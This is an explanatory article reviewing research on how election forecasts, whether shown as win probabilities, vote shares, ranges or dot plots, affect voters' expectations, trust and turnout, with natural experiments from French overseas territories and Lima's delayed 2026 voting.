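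Close races also bring more campaigning and more conversation about politics, so turnout can rise even if no one considers whether their vote could decide the result. Laboratory elections remove those influences. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024) used one and found that turnout fell as a vote became less likely to be decisive, though by less than theory predicted.

### How people read an 87% chance

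In their first study, Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race. Candidate A was well qualified and shared most of the respondent's views, and candidate B was less qualified and did not. Some respondents saw A's expected vote share, set at random between 45% and 55%. Others saw a win probability between 13% and 87%, calculated from the same simulated polls. A third group saw both. Half the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points.

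Everyone then said how certain they were that A would win or lose, what share of the vote they expected A to get, and how likely A was to win. The averages at the top of the range were:

| Average answer | Saw a 55% vote share | Saw an 87% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected vote share | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Judged chance of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability thought candidate A would win by about 29 points, when the simulated polls showed a lead of 10. Across all forecasts, people who saw only a probability were also more certain of the outcome, by 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the difference was largest when A was ahead.

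The simplest mistake was to read the probability as a vote share. Of the people who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Of those who saw only a vote share, 0.6% gave a matching probability, so chance explains very little of the 8.6%. The news site Talking Points Memo made the same mistake in its coverage, according to Towards Data Science's *Projecting Confidence*.

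But this mix-up can't account for most of the landslide. If 8.6% of the people who saw an 87% chance had written 87% for the vote share, and the rest had answered like the vote-share group, the average would have been 59.1%, not the actual 64.6%. Most of the difference must come from people who took a high chance of winning to mean a big lead. Some may have reasonably taken the question to mean A's vote share if A won, but by the researchers' figures, that would raise the right answer only from 55% to about 56%.

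Respondents also gave odds closer to 50:50 than the forecast did. Those who had just read that A had an 87% chance of winning put it at 70% on average. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate of the vote share, since anyone who expects a candidate to get 65% of the vote should be nearly sure that the candidate will win. Part of the explanation is that 38% of all respondents gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning, including 17% who answered 50% to both. Others may have had good reasons to discount the forecast, since forecasters had recently overstated Clinton's chances and polls typically miss by about twice their stated sampling error.

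Nate Silver used these results to argue that win probabilities give people a better sense of a race than vote shares do, as Messing recounted in Good Authority. The table supports him on the question of who will win, because 69.9% is closer to 87% than 59.6% is. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, Messing conceded that probabilities do slightly better on that question, but replied that the paper was about confusion rather than accuracy.

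Silver's defence does not settle whether forecasts affect turnout. A voter who thinks a candidate has a 70% chance of winning may be better informed than one who thinks the chance is 60%, but also less inclined to vote.

### Whether the two displays carried the same forecast

The hosts of FiveThirtyEight's podcast asked how a vote share of 55%, give or take 2 points, could be equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. It isn't. Messing's reply gives the calculation, using a figure from the paper's appendix. The researchers had simulated 20 surveys, with a standard deviation of 4.48 points. For the margin of error they divided this by the square root of 20, as is usual for an average of 20 surveys. For the win probability they left it undivided:

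margin of error = 2.09 × 4.48 / √20 ≈ 2.1 points

win probability = Φ((55 − 50) / 4.48) ≈ 87%

The first line, "55%, plus or minus 2", implies a standard deviation of about 1 point for the expected vote share. A candidate at 55% would then be five standard deviations above 50%, and her chance of losing would be about one in three million. If the second line, "87%", is right, the margin of error should have been about 9 points. The people who saw the first line were therefore shown a much more confident forecast than those who saw the second.

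The mismatch strengthens the paper's finding about certainty but weakens its comparison of accuracy. People who saw the more cautious forecast were still more certain about who would win, so the mismatch can't explain their extra certainty. In the accuracy comparison, someone who saw the 2-point margin and put A's chance at 60% was wrong by about 40 points, not 27. There is no single right answer for someone who saw 55% with no margin.

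The mismatch may have had little influence on people's answers, because adding the margin of error made no difference to any of their judgements. Respondents who saw only the probability had the reverse difficulty, since they couldn't work out a vote share from it without knowing the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 3 points, an 87% chance of winning corresponds to 53.4% of the vote. Their average answer was 64.6%, which would be right only if the standard deviation were about 13 points, far more than any plausible polling error.

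Other researchers have found the same exaggeration. During the 2016 campaign, Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen showed online participants either Clinton's chance of winning or her expected margin. In a study of 1,163 people, those who saw her chance estimated her vote share at 60.5%, when the forecast was 52.6%. Those who saw the margin underestimated her chance. The pattern held in later experiments with statistically equivalent forecasts. It was weakest in close contests, which limits the harm in elections where a few abstentions could change the result.

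In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested a real forecast in a race with more than two serious candidates. In the days before the first round of France's 2022 presidential election, they showed 2,934 people The Economist's forecast in different forms, or no forecast. The probabilities were for reaching the second round, not winning the presidency. People who saw only the probabilities expected Emmanuel Macron to get nearly 5 points more of the vote than people who saw no forecast. People who saw only the expected vote shares expected him to get nearly 5 points less, which brought them closer to the real result. Among people who saw both, the two effects cancelled out.

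The French results suggest that probabilities do not always make people more certain. When Barnfield and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest share that Macron and Marine Le Pen might get, people who had seen probabilities gave a wider range. They were less sure of the vote shares, even though their estimates of them were higher. The experiment did not measure turnout.

### The voting game

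Asking people whether they will vote reveals little about the effect of a forecast. In the Senate study, about 93% said they would, whichever display they saw, and saying so takes no effort. Westwood and colleagues found preliminary signs that more extreme probabilities made people slightly less likely to say they would vote, but called this result exploratory. Urminsky and Shen combined four of their studies, totaling 854 people, and found no significant effect on voting intentions.

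In their second study, Westwood and colleagues therefore charged people to vote. They recruited 1,171 people from an online panel and gave each $15 to play with. At the start of each of five rounds, the computer placed each player in team A or team B, and players said whether they meant to vote. They then saw a vote share and a win probability, supposedly based on everyone's answers. The researchers had actually drawn both numbers at random, ensuring only that they favoured the same team. Each player could then pay $1 to vote, which would raise their team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, whether or not they had voted.

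Players voted less often as the win probability moved away from 50%. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower at a 70% win probability than at 50% (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and 6.9 points lower at 90% (3.6 to 10.2). Published forecasts gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, which is roughly the same range.

The researchers detected no effect of the displayed vote share, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out because the displayed shares ran only from 40% to 60%. The estimated effect per point was similar to that of win probability. Voting fell by 0.17 points for each point of win probability away from 50%, and by 0.13 points for each point of vote share. For a 60% to 40% split, the vote share estimate is compatible with anything from a 5-point fall in voting to a 2-point rise.

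The probability had a significantly larger effect once Westwood and colleagues adjusted for the difference in range. The adjusted comparison is more useful for real elections, where a lead of a few points can mean a 90% chance of winning.

A player who cared only about money should almost never have voted. The difference between winning and losing was $4, so a $1 vote was worth buying only if

P × $4 > $1

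which requires P to be above one quarter. Even in a dead heat, that takes a very small electorate. If ten other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance that they tie is 252 in 1,024, already just below a quarter. Players who stayed out after seeing lopsided odds saved money, so the fall in voting doesn't show that the probability misled them. They may have been correcting an earlier mistake.

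The players also did not seem to calculate the probability that their vote would be decisive. In a further experiment with 238 people, the researchers varied the stated size of the group from about 32 to 512, and it made no difference. Size also made no difference in groups of 4 to 21, where one vote matters much more. The effect of the win probability did not depend on people's scores on a numeracy test. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people have a rough sense of whether their vote might count, and that they lose this sense when the odds of winning are very high or very low.

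The game gives good evidence that a win probability can discourage people from paying for a vote, but the size of the effect is harder to apply to a real election. Players had joined their team seconds earlier and had no candidate to care about, so D, the benefit of voting regardless of the outcome, was probably close to zero. In a presidential election, D is the main reason many people vote, and a forecast does nothing to reduce it. Voters also choose once, after months of news and conversation, and many decide whether to vote before they see any forecast. The game also guaranteed that every player saw the probability, which no real forecaster can do.

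### The dispute over turnout in 2016

Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Winning all three would have made her president. Westwood and colleagues compared these margins with the results of their game and wrote that the effects were large enough to alter turnout meaningfully in marginal states.

Their argument depends on the forecasts having discouraged Democrats more than Republicans. In the game, players voted less whether the odds were for or against their team, and the researchers found no evidence that it mattered which team was favored. If voters behaved like the players, Trump's supporters should also have stayed at home, because the forecasts gave him little chance.

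Westwood and colleagues give two reasons to expect a lopsided effect. First, Democrats probably saw more forecasts. On Facebook, mainly left-leaning users shared links to sites with win probabilities, and cable channels with liberal audiences mentioned the odds more often. Second, respondents in the Senate study gained more confidence from good odds for their candidate than they lost from bad ones. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows who saw the odds in 2016 and then failed to vote. iMediaEthics objected that the researchers had no direct evidence of what voters knew about the forecasts.

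A rough calculation shows how much the outcome depends on this asymmetry. Suppose Democrats are half of the electorate and 60% of people vote. The forecasts would have had to lower Democratic turnout by about one percentage point more than Republican turnout to swing Wisconsin from Clinton to Trump. If the game's 3.4-point fall applied to Democrats alone, it would have reduced her margin by nearly 3 points, easily enough to lose all three states. An equal fall in both parties' turnout would have left her margin unchanged.

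The comparison with even odds also exaggerates the effect the forecasters could have had. Even without a published win probability, voters would have known from the polls that Clinton was ahead, so the relevant measure is how much the probabilities added to that impression.

Surveys of real voters suggest a much smaller effect than the game did. Since 1952 the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has asked people before presidential elections whether they expect a close race or think one candidate will "win by quite a bit". Westwood and colleagues estimate that people who expect a clear win are about 2.5 percentage points less likely to vote, after adjusting for past voting, party, year and the actual margin. In 2016 more than 30% of Democrats expected a clear win, the highest share since 2000.

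iMediaEthics used these figures to estimate the damage. It put the share expecting a clear win at 35% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, a gap of 15 points. Multiplying the gap by 2.5% gives a fall of about 0.4 points in Democratic turnout. On the same assumptions as before, that takes about 0.3 points off Clinton's margin. It would have been enough to lose Michigan but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, and Trump would have won without Michigan.

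Even that estimate attributes the whole gap between the parties to the forecasts, although Democrats also heard from commentators and friends, and saw in polls, that Clinton would win. The association with turnout may not be causal either. People who follow politics less closely may be more likely to expect an easy win and less likely to vote.

During the campaign, Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute asked 171 people what the published win probabilities meant, and 19% got it wrong, mostly by reading them as vote shares. Collins reports in *One-Fifth of Americans Can’t Understand Election Predictions* that 77% of those who got it wrong said they would vote, compared with 87% of the rest. But 19% of 171 is only about 32 people, so the ten-point gap could easily be chance. Education could also explain it, since better-educated people are more likely both to understand probabilities and to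 vote.

Gelman agreed with Westwood and colleagues that win probabilities are a poor way to inform the public, and thought misreading was only part of the problem. A candidate forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, is in a statistical tie by the traditional standard but has an 84% chance of winning. Even a reader who understands probability has to reconcile those two descriptions. But he doubted that changing how forecasters present a number could have a large effect on behaviour, because so many other things influence whether people vote. He also thought the null results on voting intentions were too noisy to rule out an effect that could matter in a close election, and concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing one.

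Messing gave a similar answer in Good Authority in 2018, writing that neither his team's work nor any other research he knew of could show that forecasts had kept enough Democrats at home to affect the result. The published paper calls for field experiments to test the effect on people deciding whether to vote in a real election.

Some forecasters changed their practice without waiting for that evidence. After the election, Wang said he would focus on margins because people are so used to reading percentages as vote shares. He thought "a lead of two percentage points, plus or minus two percentage points" conveyed the uncertainty at once, although respondents in the Senate study had ignored that kind of margin of error. FiveThirtyEight kept its probabilities but changed how it displayed them. Westwood and colleagues note that its podcast cited their paper as an influence on the decision.

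## Ways of displaying a probability, tested on election audiences

Showing a vote share instead of a win probability leads people to underestimate the favorite's chance of winning rather than overestimate the margin. In *High Chances and Close Margins* (Urminsky, Shen and Nero, 2018), people who saw Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 expected too big a victory. Those who saw only her expected vote share, which averaged 52.7%, guessed that FiveThirtyEight gave her a 59% chance of winning, when it gave her 74%.

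The study ran in five waves between August and November 2016, with 1,244 online participants. The researchers asked participants to guess the website's other number instead of making their own prediction, to reduce the influence of wishful thinking.

Forecasters disagreed about how to turn Clinton's lead into a probability, so the website's own figures could have been inconsistent. Urminsky and colleagues therefore gave 197 people a problem with a definite answer. A jar holds 99 red and green marbles, with every mix equally likely, and a statistician draws 20, putting each one back. If 12 are red, the jar holds 58.5 red marbles on average, and the chance that most are red is 81%. Participants saw either the expected margin or the chance, and earned up to $1 for guessing the other accurately. They made the same errors as the election audience. The experiment shows that the errors persist when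 the two figures are exactly equivalent, although few people could do this calculation in their heads.

More extreme beliefs sometimes led to better decisions. In another experiment, 418 people could bet up to $5 on a basketball game, and each $1 bet on the winner paid $3. When one team had a 91% chance of winning, people who saw that probability bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on the underdog, compared with $1.62 more among people who saw the expected lead of 14 points. A dollar on the favourite returned $2.73 on average, so the people who saw the probability came closer to the most profitable bet. When the favourite's chance was 56%, the format made no significant difference.

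Wording also affects how people judge a forecaster once they know the result. Across seven experiments, *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* found that people rate a forecast as more accurate when it gives the probability of the outcome that happened. After Trump's victory, "Trump has a 29% chance of winning" should seem more accurate than "Clinton has a 71% chance of winning". The effect appeared even among people who saw both versions and agreed they were equivalent.

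### The 2022 midterm experiment

Laboratory tasks leave out the feelings people have about a real election. For *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast 33 governor elections in the 2022 midterms, and recruited 1,327 people in 15 states. They surveyed everyone in the second half of October, before showing them the site. Between October 27 and Election Day, 1,020 returned to see their own state's forecast, and 884 came back from November 16 to 23 to see it next to the result.

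The site randomly assigned each person to one of four displays and showed them the same one on both visits. All four displays used the same model.

- A single dot plot showed 100 possible election results as dots, with a caption such as "out of 100 possible election outcomes, Kemp wins 73".
- A double dot plot gave each candidate a separate set of dots.
- Shaded bars showed the range of vote shares that each candidate got in 95% of simulated elections, without a win probability in the caption.
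- An animated board, modelled on the television game Plinko, dropped balls through rows of pegs until they formed a dot plot.

Trust in the forecast, rated on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as accuracy and fairness, rose by 0.50 points after people saw one favouring a Democrat and by 0.82 after they saw one favouring a Republican. Part of the rise may come from a change in the questions, because the first survey asked about election forecasts in general and the second about the one shown. Emotions changed less consistently. Forecasts of a Democratic win raised positive feelings by 0.35 points and lowered negative ones by 0.30, while forecasts of a Republican win left negative feelings almost unchanged.

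The ranges usually had the strongest effects. On Election Day, people who saw them trusted the forecast 0.29 points more than people who saw the Plinko board did, and rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher than people who saw the single dot plot. Voting intention was also 0.73 points higher with the double dot plot than with the single one. The ranges and the double dot plot both show the candidates side by side with a visible overlap, which may make a race look closer. In their written answers, 29% of people who saw the ranges said that votes count in a close election, compared with 11% of those who saw the single dot plot.

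These results can't show whether forecasts as a whole encourage or discourage voting, because the researchers had no group without a forecast and didn't ask about voting in the first survey. In their own explanations, 9% of people said seeing their candidate ahead would put them off voting, while 7% said it would encourage them. For seeing their candidate behind, the figures were 6% and 9%. Another 29% said they would vote regardless or decide on other grounds. The sample was also unusually active in politics, since 77% said they had voted, compared with a turnout of 46%.

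Republicans felt better about a predicted win for their side than Democrats did about one for theirs, and trusted the forecast more. Democrats felt worse about a predicted defeat than Republicans did. The single dot plot, one of the clearest displays, produced large differences between the parties in emotion and trust, and the more confusing double dot plot produced smaller ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear display helps people connect the forecast with what they already believe. Before the election, the most common reason people gave for trusting the forecast was that it matched their expectations, which 25% mentioned. Only 2% mentioned that it accounted for uncertainty, and 10% suspected the site of an improper motive, such as helping a party.

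Nevada was the only state where the model's favourite lost. Compared with a hypothetical correct forecast there, the wrong forecast lowered trust by about a quarter of a point and raised negative emotions by half a point. It had no clear effect on people's intention to vote in future, and its effects did not differ conclusively between displays or parties. One state gives little evidence about how people react to wrong forecasts in general. Yang and colleagues declined to recommend any of the four displays.

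### Trust over ten invented elections

*In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 498 people, which simulated ten presidential elections with win probabilities from 5% to 94%. The favourite lost two of the ten, so participants saw misses that a real election season might not include. Each forecasting website displayed the probabilities in its own way, and after each result participants chose which website to use next time. The experiments measured trust through these choices as well as through ratings.

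The researchers added a text display, such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", with a range of electoral votes underneath. By the last election of the first experiment, 44% chose the text, 37% the dots and 18% the ranges. In the second experiment, 66% chose the dots and 34% the Plinko board. The third compared the text with the dots, and 56% chose the text and 44% the dots. Ratings of accuracy and trustworthiness differed much less than the choices did.

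The task may explain why the poor result for ranges seems to contradict the 2022 study. Participants received 10 cents more for voting than for abstaining if their candidate won, and 10 cents less if the candidate lost. Their votes had no influence on the result, so the best strategy was to vote only when the candidate's chance was above 50%. The range display was the only one without a win probability in its headline, and people who saw it followed the odds less closely. When their candidate's chance was 15%, they voted 16% of the time, compared with 9% for people who saw dots. At an 85% chance, they voted 89% of the time, compared with 97% for people who saw dots.

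Under these rules, voting rose with the candidate's chances, whereas a discouraging effect would have made it fall. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about turnout in real elections. It is better evidence that people who want to know who will win prefer a display that shows this directly.

Yang and colleagues also tried marking the actual result on the original forecast, to show people that an upset had been among the possible outcomes. This made little difference to trust on average and sometimes lowered it, perhaps by reminding people of the miss. In an unplanned analysis, supporters of the Democratic candidate tended to prefer dots, while everyone else tended to prefer text. The researchers recommend starting with text and offering a dot plot to readers who want one.

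### One forecast in four formats

Suppose a candidate has an expected vote share of 52.5% and the standard deviation is 3 points. Her chance of winning is 80%, and a forecaster could display it in any of these ways:

| Format | What readers see | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% chance of winning" | Expecting a landslide |
| Frequency | "Wins 4 in 5 simulated elections" | Treating victory as almost certain |
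| Range | "46.6% to 58.4% of the vote in 95% of simulated elections" | Judging the race by how much the bars overlap |
| Words | "Likely to win" | Supplying very different probabilities |

The evidence for the first error is strong, since Urminsky and colleagues found it in elections, basketball and marbles, and Westwood and colleagues found it in their invented Senate race. A frequency such as "4 in 5" makes it clearer that the number refers to repeated elections, but it doesn't stop people from rounding up. Before their main experiments, Yang and colleagues estimated how people treat a forecast when they have to make a decision, such as which candidate to bet on. In simplified form,

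perceived chance = Φ(β × Φ⁻¹(stated chance))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and Φ converts it back. A β of 1 means people take the forecast at face value, and a higher β means they exaggerate towards certainty. The estimates were 1.55 for ranges, 2.02 for dots and 2.14 for text. People would treat an 80% chance as about 90% if they saw ranges, and as about 96% if they saw dots or text. Each estimate came from only about 50 people. None of the displays gave a bare percentage, so the comparison doesn't show whether "4 in 5" works better than "80%".

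This exaggeration looks inconsistent with the Senate study, in which people who saw an 87% chance estimated it at 70% on average. People may hedge when asked for a number but act as if the favourite is nearly certain to win. If so, a survey that collects only numerical estimates will miss part of the effect.

The researchers tried to correct the exaggeration by making the forecast look less certain and telling readers they had done so. In text, an 80% chance would become "65 in 100". The correction had little effect on trust, but it would damage the forecaster's record, because candidates shown at 65% would win 80% of the time.

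Readers shown a range can make a different mistake. In the example, the opponent's range runs from 41.6% to 53.4%, so more than half of each bar overlaps the other, and the race may look like a toss-up. The forecaster's choice of range also matters, because a 50% range for the favourite would run from 50.5% to 54.5%, entirely on the winning side of the line. Readers can also misread dots. When Yang and colleagues interviewed 13 people about early designs, 12 mistook a dot or similar mark for something real, such as a vote, a district or a poll.

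Describing a probability in words avoids false precision but leaves readers to guess the number. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologists Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and their colleagues found that people attach widely different probabilities to terms such as "probable". Told that a candidate is "likely to win", one reader might assume a 60% chance and another 95%.

### False precision and the forecaster's reputation

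A percentage can look more exact than the polls justify. If a candidate with an 80% chance of winning saw her expected vote share fall from 52.5% to 52%, her chance would fall to 75%. One point of win probability therefore corresponds to about a tenth of a point of vote share, which is too small for any pollster to measure. A forecaster who publishes 79.8% has no basis for the 8 and very little for the 9. But rounding to the nearest ten can exaggerate small changes, since a move from 84% to 86% would appear as a jump from 80% to 90%.

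For the same reason, daily changes in the odds are often noise. Gelman argued in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) that forecasters still have an incentive to let their numbers jump around, because each change gives them something to report.

Forecasters have reasons both to overstate and to understate their confidence. Readers want to know who will win, and a bold forecast attracts attention even if it turns out to be wrong. Wang, for example, had treated a Clinton victory as nearly certain, yet he was explaining the polls in the New York Times soon after the election. But an upset may harm a forecaster's reputation more than a correct call helps it, which is a reason to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. FiveThirtyEight's political record up to 2019 is consistent with understated confidence, since events it gave an 80% chance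 happened about 88% of the time. However, the record covers only a few election years, so luck could explain the gap.

A broadcaster can also fear looking foolish. On election night in 1952, CBS's computer gave Dwight Eisenhower 100 to 1 odds of winning, although polls had shown his opponent ahead. CBS asked the model's author to check it, and after a rerun the network reported odds of 8 to 7. Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes, four more than the computer had originally predicted, and CBS then admitted what it had done.

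### Newsroom choices

Some forecasters have made the win probability less prominent. For the 2020 election, FiveThirtyEight led with a grid of small maps, coloured red or blue in proportion to each candidate's chances, and used a cartoon fox to remind readers about unlikely outcomes. The Economist's 2021 forecast for Germany went further, leading with ranges and leaving out win probabilities and single best estimates. Jessica Hullman thought this struck a nice balance in *Forecast displays that emphasize uncertainty* (2021).

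She had been less sure a year earlier. In *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020), she suspected that readers who wanted a win probability would work one out from the ranges anyway. In an experiment she ran with Alex Kale and Matthew Kay, many people did this by looking at the distance between two averages and ignoring the spread around them. Readers who do the same with an election forecast could arrive at a less accurate probability than the one the forecaster left out.

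Showing uncertainty may also hurt newsrooms. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust, but new research shows it makes people more likely to doubt data* (2026) describes research in which showing uncertainty sharply lowered people's ratings of how accurate and correct the information was, but barely changed ratings of honesty and fairness. An editor who wants viewers to trust a graphic therefore has a reason to leave the uncertainty out, even if a plain number makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

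*Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard of incoming vote counts during the 2024 election and found that it slightly reduced belief in evidence of fraud. Interviewees had mixed views about whether live forecasts were useful.

Defenders argue that forecasts help people make sense of all the available information, according to the New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *What's the point of election forecasts* (2024). Without forecasts, readers may rely on single polls. Suppose the candidate expected to get 52.5% really has that much support, and ten pollsters each interview 1,000 people. Even if sampling is the only source of error, there is a 44% chance that at least one poll will show her behind, and that poll may well get the most coverage. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts*, Gelman accepted that pundits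 can now do about as well as the forecasts, but said this is partly because they know about respected forecasts.

This is a good argument for combining polls but a weaker one for leading with a win probability, since a forecaster can publish the expected vote share and a range instead. In 2026, though, readers can easily find a probability elsewhere. Television networks show market odds as a single percentage, so a forecaster who drops her own figure may leave her audience with Kalshi's.

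## Voters who saw estimates before voting: French overseas territories and Peru

Occasionally, an accident of timing lets some citizens vote after learning how everyone else has voted. This happened for decades in French presidential elections and in Lima in April 2026. Unlike surveys and games, these cases can show how people vote when a real office is at stake.

### French territories that voted after the result was known

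French broadcasters may not release exit polls until 8 p.m. on election Sunday, when the last mainland polling stations close. At that hour it is still morning in French Polynesia and early afternoon in Guadeloupe, Martinique and French Guiana. Until 2005, voters there could therefore see the result on television before voting. A reform that took effect that year moved their vote to Saturday, the day before the mainland's. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) used the change to measure how knowing the result had affected voters.

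The estimates left little doubt about who had won. They were typically within 0.3 percentage points of a candidate's final share, and the western territories had only about 1.5% of the French electorate. In the 1981 run-off, for example, the western territories had 470,000 registered voters, and the winner led by 1.25 million votes elsewhere.

Turnout in the western territories rose sharply at the first presidential election after the reform, but it also rose everywhere else in France. Morton and colleagues therefore compared the western territories with the eastern ones, such as New Caledonia, which had always voted before the mainland result came out.

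| Average turnout | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
| Eastern territories | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

If turnout in the west would otherwise have risen as much as in the east, the reform added about 10 points (11 using unrounded figures). The paper's conclusion gives about 12. Estimates that add the mainland and all the elections from 1981 to 2012 range from 6 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers model each area's long-term trend. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since the evidence comes from five territories and one reform.

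The reform also moved voting to Saturday, which may suit more people. To check for this and other local causes, Morton and colleagues repeated the comparison for parliamentary elections, in which each territory chooses its own representatives and the mainland result doesn't settle the local race. Turnout in these elections rose 4 points more in the west than in the east, but the difference was zero when they weighted the territories by size. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. This makes a Saturday effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the margins of error are wide and, in the simplest comparison, the gap between 11 and 4 points could be due to chance.

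A later French case shows a smaller drop in turnout. Belgian and Swiss media, which French law doesn't bind, often publish exit polls while French polling stations are still open. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different hours, in both rounds and in earlier elections, and finds that it fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points after these outlets published exit polls in the second round. A smaller effect makes sense because many people had already voted by then and others never saw the foreign websites.

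American evidence is weaker. In 1980 NBC declared Ronald Reagan president at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, and Jimmy Carter conceded before polls closed in the West. Morton and colleagues call the research on that night mixed, and other scholars have criticised the surveys behind much of it as unreliable.

Voters in the western territories had, in effect, seen a reliable forecast of 100%. A forecast of 85% or 90% leaves room for an upset, so the 11-point drop in turnout is probably closer to the maximum effect of win probabilities than to a typical one.

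### Did the territories follow the winner?

Morton and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect. For each round of voting, they tested how well the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up in the rest of France predicted the same candidate's margin in the western territories. Each extra point of lead elsewhere was associated with 1.18 more points in the west before the reform and 4.04 fewer after it. They conclude that voters who knew the winner tended to vote for him, and call this the best available evidence of a bandwagon effect.

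This is a poor basis for a general rule, however, because the second figure depends on just two elections.

Nicolas Sarkozy led nationally by 5 to 6 points in the two rounds of 2007, and François Hollande led by 1 to 3 points in the two rounds of 2012. If the western territories simply liked Hollande better, the smaller national lead would coincide with the larger local lead, and the figure would turn negative even if nobody had followed a winner. The estimate also can't separate people who switched to the winner from supporters of the loser who stayed at home. The turnout finding is much stronger than this one.

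### Voting a day late in Lima

Peru held the first round of its presidential election on Sunday, April 12, 2026, alongside elections to Congress. Ballot materials failed to reach 13 polling places in southern Lima, where 55,261 people were registered, and the electoral authority extended voting there to Monday. The polling firms Ipsos and Datum published their exit polls at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the Monday voting. *Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) compares the votes cast on Monday with those cast nearby on Sunday.

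Both exit polls put Keiko Fujimori first with under 17%. A candidate needs more than half the valid votes to win outright, so the top two would go to a run-off. It was unclear who would finish second. Datum had Rafael López Aliaga in second place, and Ipsos had Roberto Sánchez.

About 42% of registered electors at the delayed polling places had not completed secondary school, compared with 31% at the 351 southern Lima polling places that voted on Sunday. Gallardo and colleagues therefore used a computer program to select 39 Sunday places whose weighted averages closely matched those of the delayed places on nine characteristics, including age, education and votes in 2021. The program assigned each delayed place between one and seven of these as its comparison group. The estimated effect is the average of the 13 differences between the delayed places and their comparison groups.

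| Candidate | Datum exit poll | Ipsos exit poll | Matched Sunday places | Effect of voting on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimori | 16.5% | 16.6% | 14.2% | +0.8 points |
| López Aliaga | 12.8% | 11.0% | 8.7% | +3.9 |
| Nieto | 11.6% | 10.7% | 9.7% | +11.2 |
| Belmont | 10.5% | 11.8% | 8.0% | −2.8 |
| Sánchez | 10.0% | 12.1% | 2.8% | +1.2 |
| López Chau | 8.6% | 7.1% | 3.8% | −2.9 |
| Álvarez | 7.1% | 7.0% | 7.1% | −4.4 |
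| All others | 22.9% | 23.7% | 14.2% | −9.9 |

The last two columns are shares of all registered electors, including those who didn't vote, so they are lower than the exit-poll figures. Jorge Nieto's support more than doubled, to about 21% of registered electors, and the minor candidates together lost about 70% of their support. Blank and invalid ballots fell by 2.9 points. Only Fujimori's change is small enough to be due to chance.

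Matching can't rule out differences that the researchers didn't measure. But Nieto did better at all 13 delayed places than at their comparison places, and a hidden difference would have to multiply the odds of a delay almost sevenfold to explain his gain. Slightly more than doubling the odds would be enough to explain Sánchez's much smaller gain. These thresholds are approximate because there were only 13 delayed places.

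The 5.8-point rise in abstention is much weaker evidence about the effect of exit polls. Monday was a working day, and the authorities had announced that affected voters would not be fined for abstaining. Either could have kept people at home even without exit polls. The rise also appeared at only nine of the 13 places, and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers leave out any one of four of them. The exit polls showed a very close race for second place, which should have given people more reason to vote.

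The delay explains the shifts between candidates less convincingly, because staying at home can't raise any candidate's share of registered electors. The four candidates whose support rose gained 17.1 points in total. Unless Monday voting brought in many people who would have skipped Sunday, roughly one elector in six must have switched candidates or cast a valid vote instead of a blank or invalid one.

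It is less clear what these voters responded to, because by Monday they could also see partial official results and a day of news. Ricardo Belmont, who was 80 and had spoken of a health problem days earlier, had not turned up to vote. That may be why he lost support even though exit polls showed him still in contention.

### Backing a viable candidate

Strategic voters, who switch from a favourite with no chance to an acceptable candidate who still has one, respond to the same published numbers as people who join a bandwagon. In Lima, the two groups would have moved in different directions, because a bandwagon would have favoured Fujimori, the clear leader. He gained almost nothing, and the large gains went to candidates competing for second place.

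Gallardo and colleagues describe this choice with a model. In one version, the appeal of a candidate to a voter is

appeal = m × (ρ + β × q)

Here m is how much the voter likes the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is the candidate's perceived chance of reaching the run-off. The weights ρ and β set how much the voter cares about expressing a preference and about backing someone who can qualify.

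Suppose ρ is 1 and β is 4, and a voter rates a minor candidate at 1, a centrist at 0.8 and the front-runner at 0.1. If the voter gives both the minor candidate and the centrist a 15% chance of winning, their appeal is 1.6 and 1.28, so the voter chooses the minor candidate. If an exit poll changes those estimates to 2% and 40%, their appeal becomes 1.08 and 2.08, and the voter switches to the centrist. The front-runner's appeal is 0.48 even with a 95% chance. In this model, a good chance of winning adds little to the appeal of a candidate the voter dislikes, whereas a bandwagon voter would value a good chance for its own sake.

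The researchers did not estimate these weights, and viability alone doesn't explain who gained. Nieto was third in one exit poll and fifth in the other, yet he gained far more than either of the candidates placed second. One plausible reason is that Datum's figures pointed to a run-off between two right-wing candidates, and Nieto, a centrist, was acceptable to many people who wanted to prevent it. Sánchez, on the left, had little local support to build on. He still reached the run-off, so Monday's voters had not united behind the candidate with the best chance of stopping López Aliaga.

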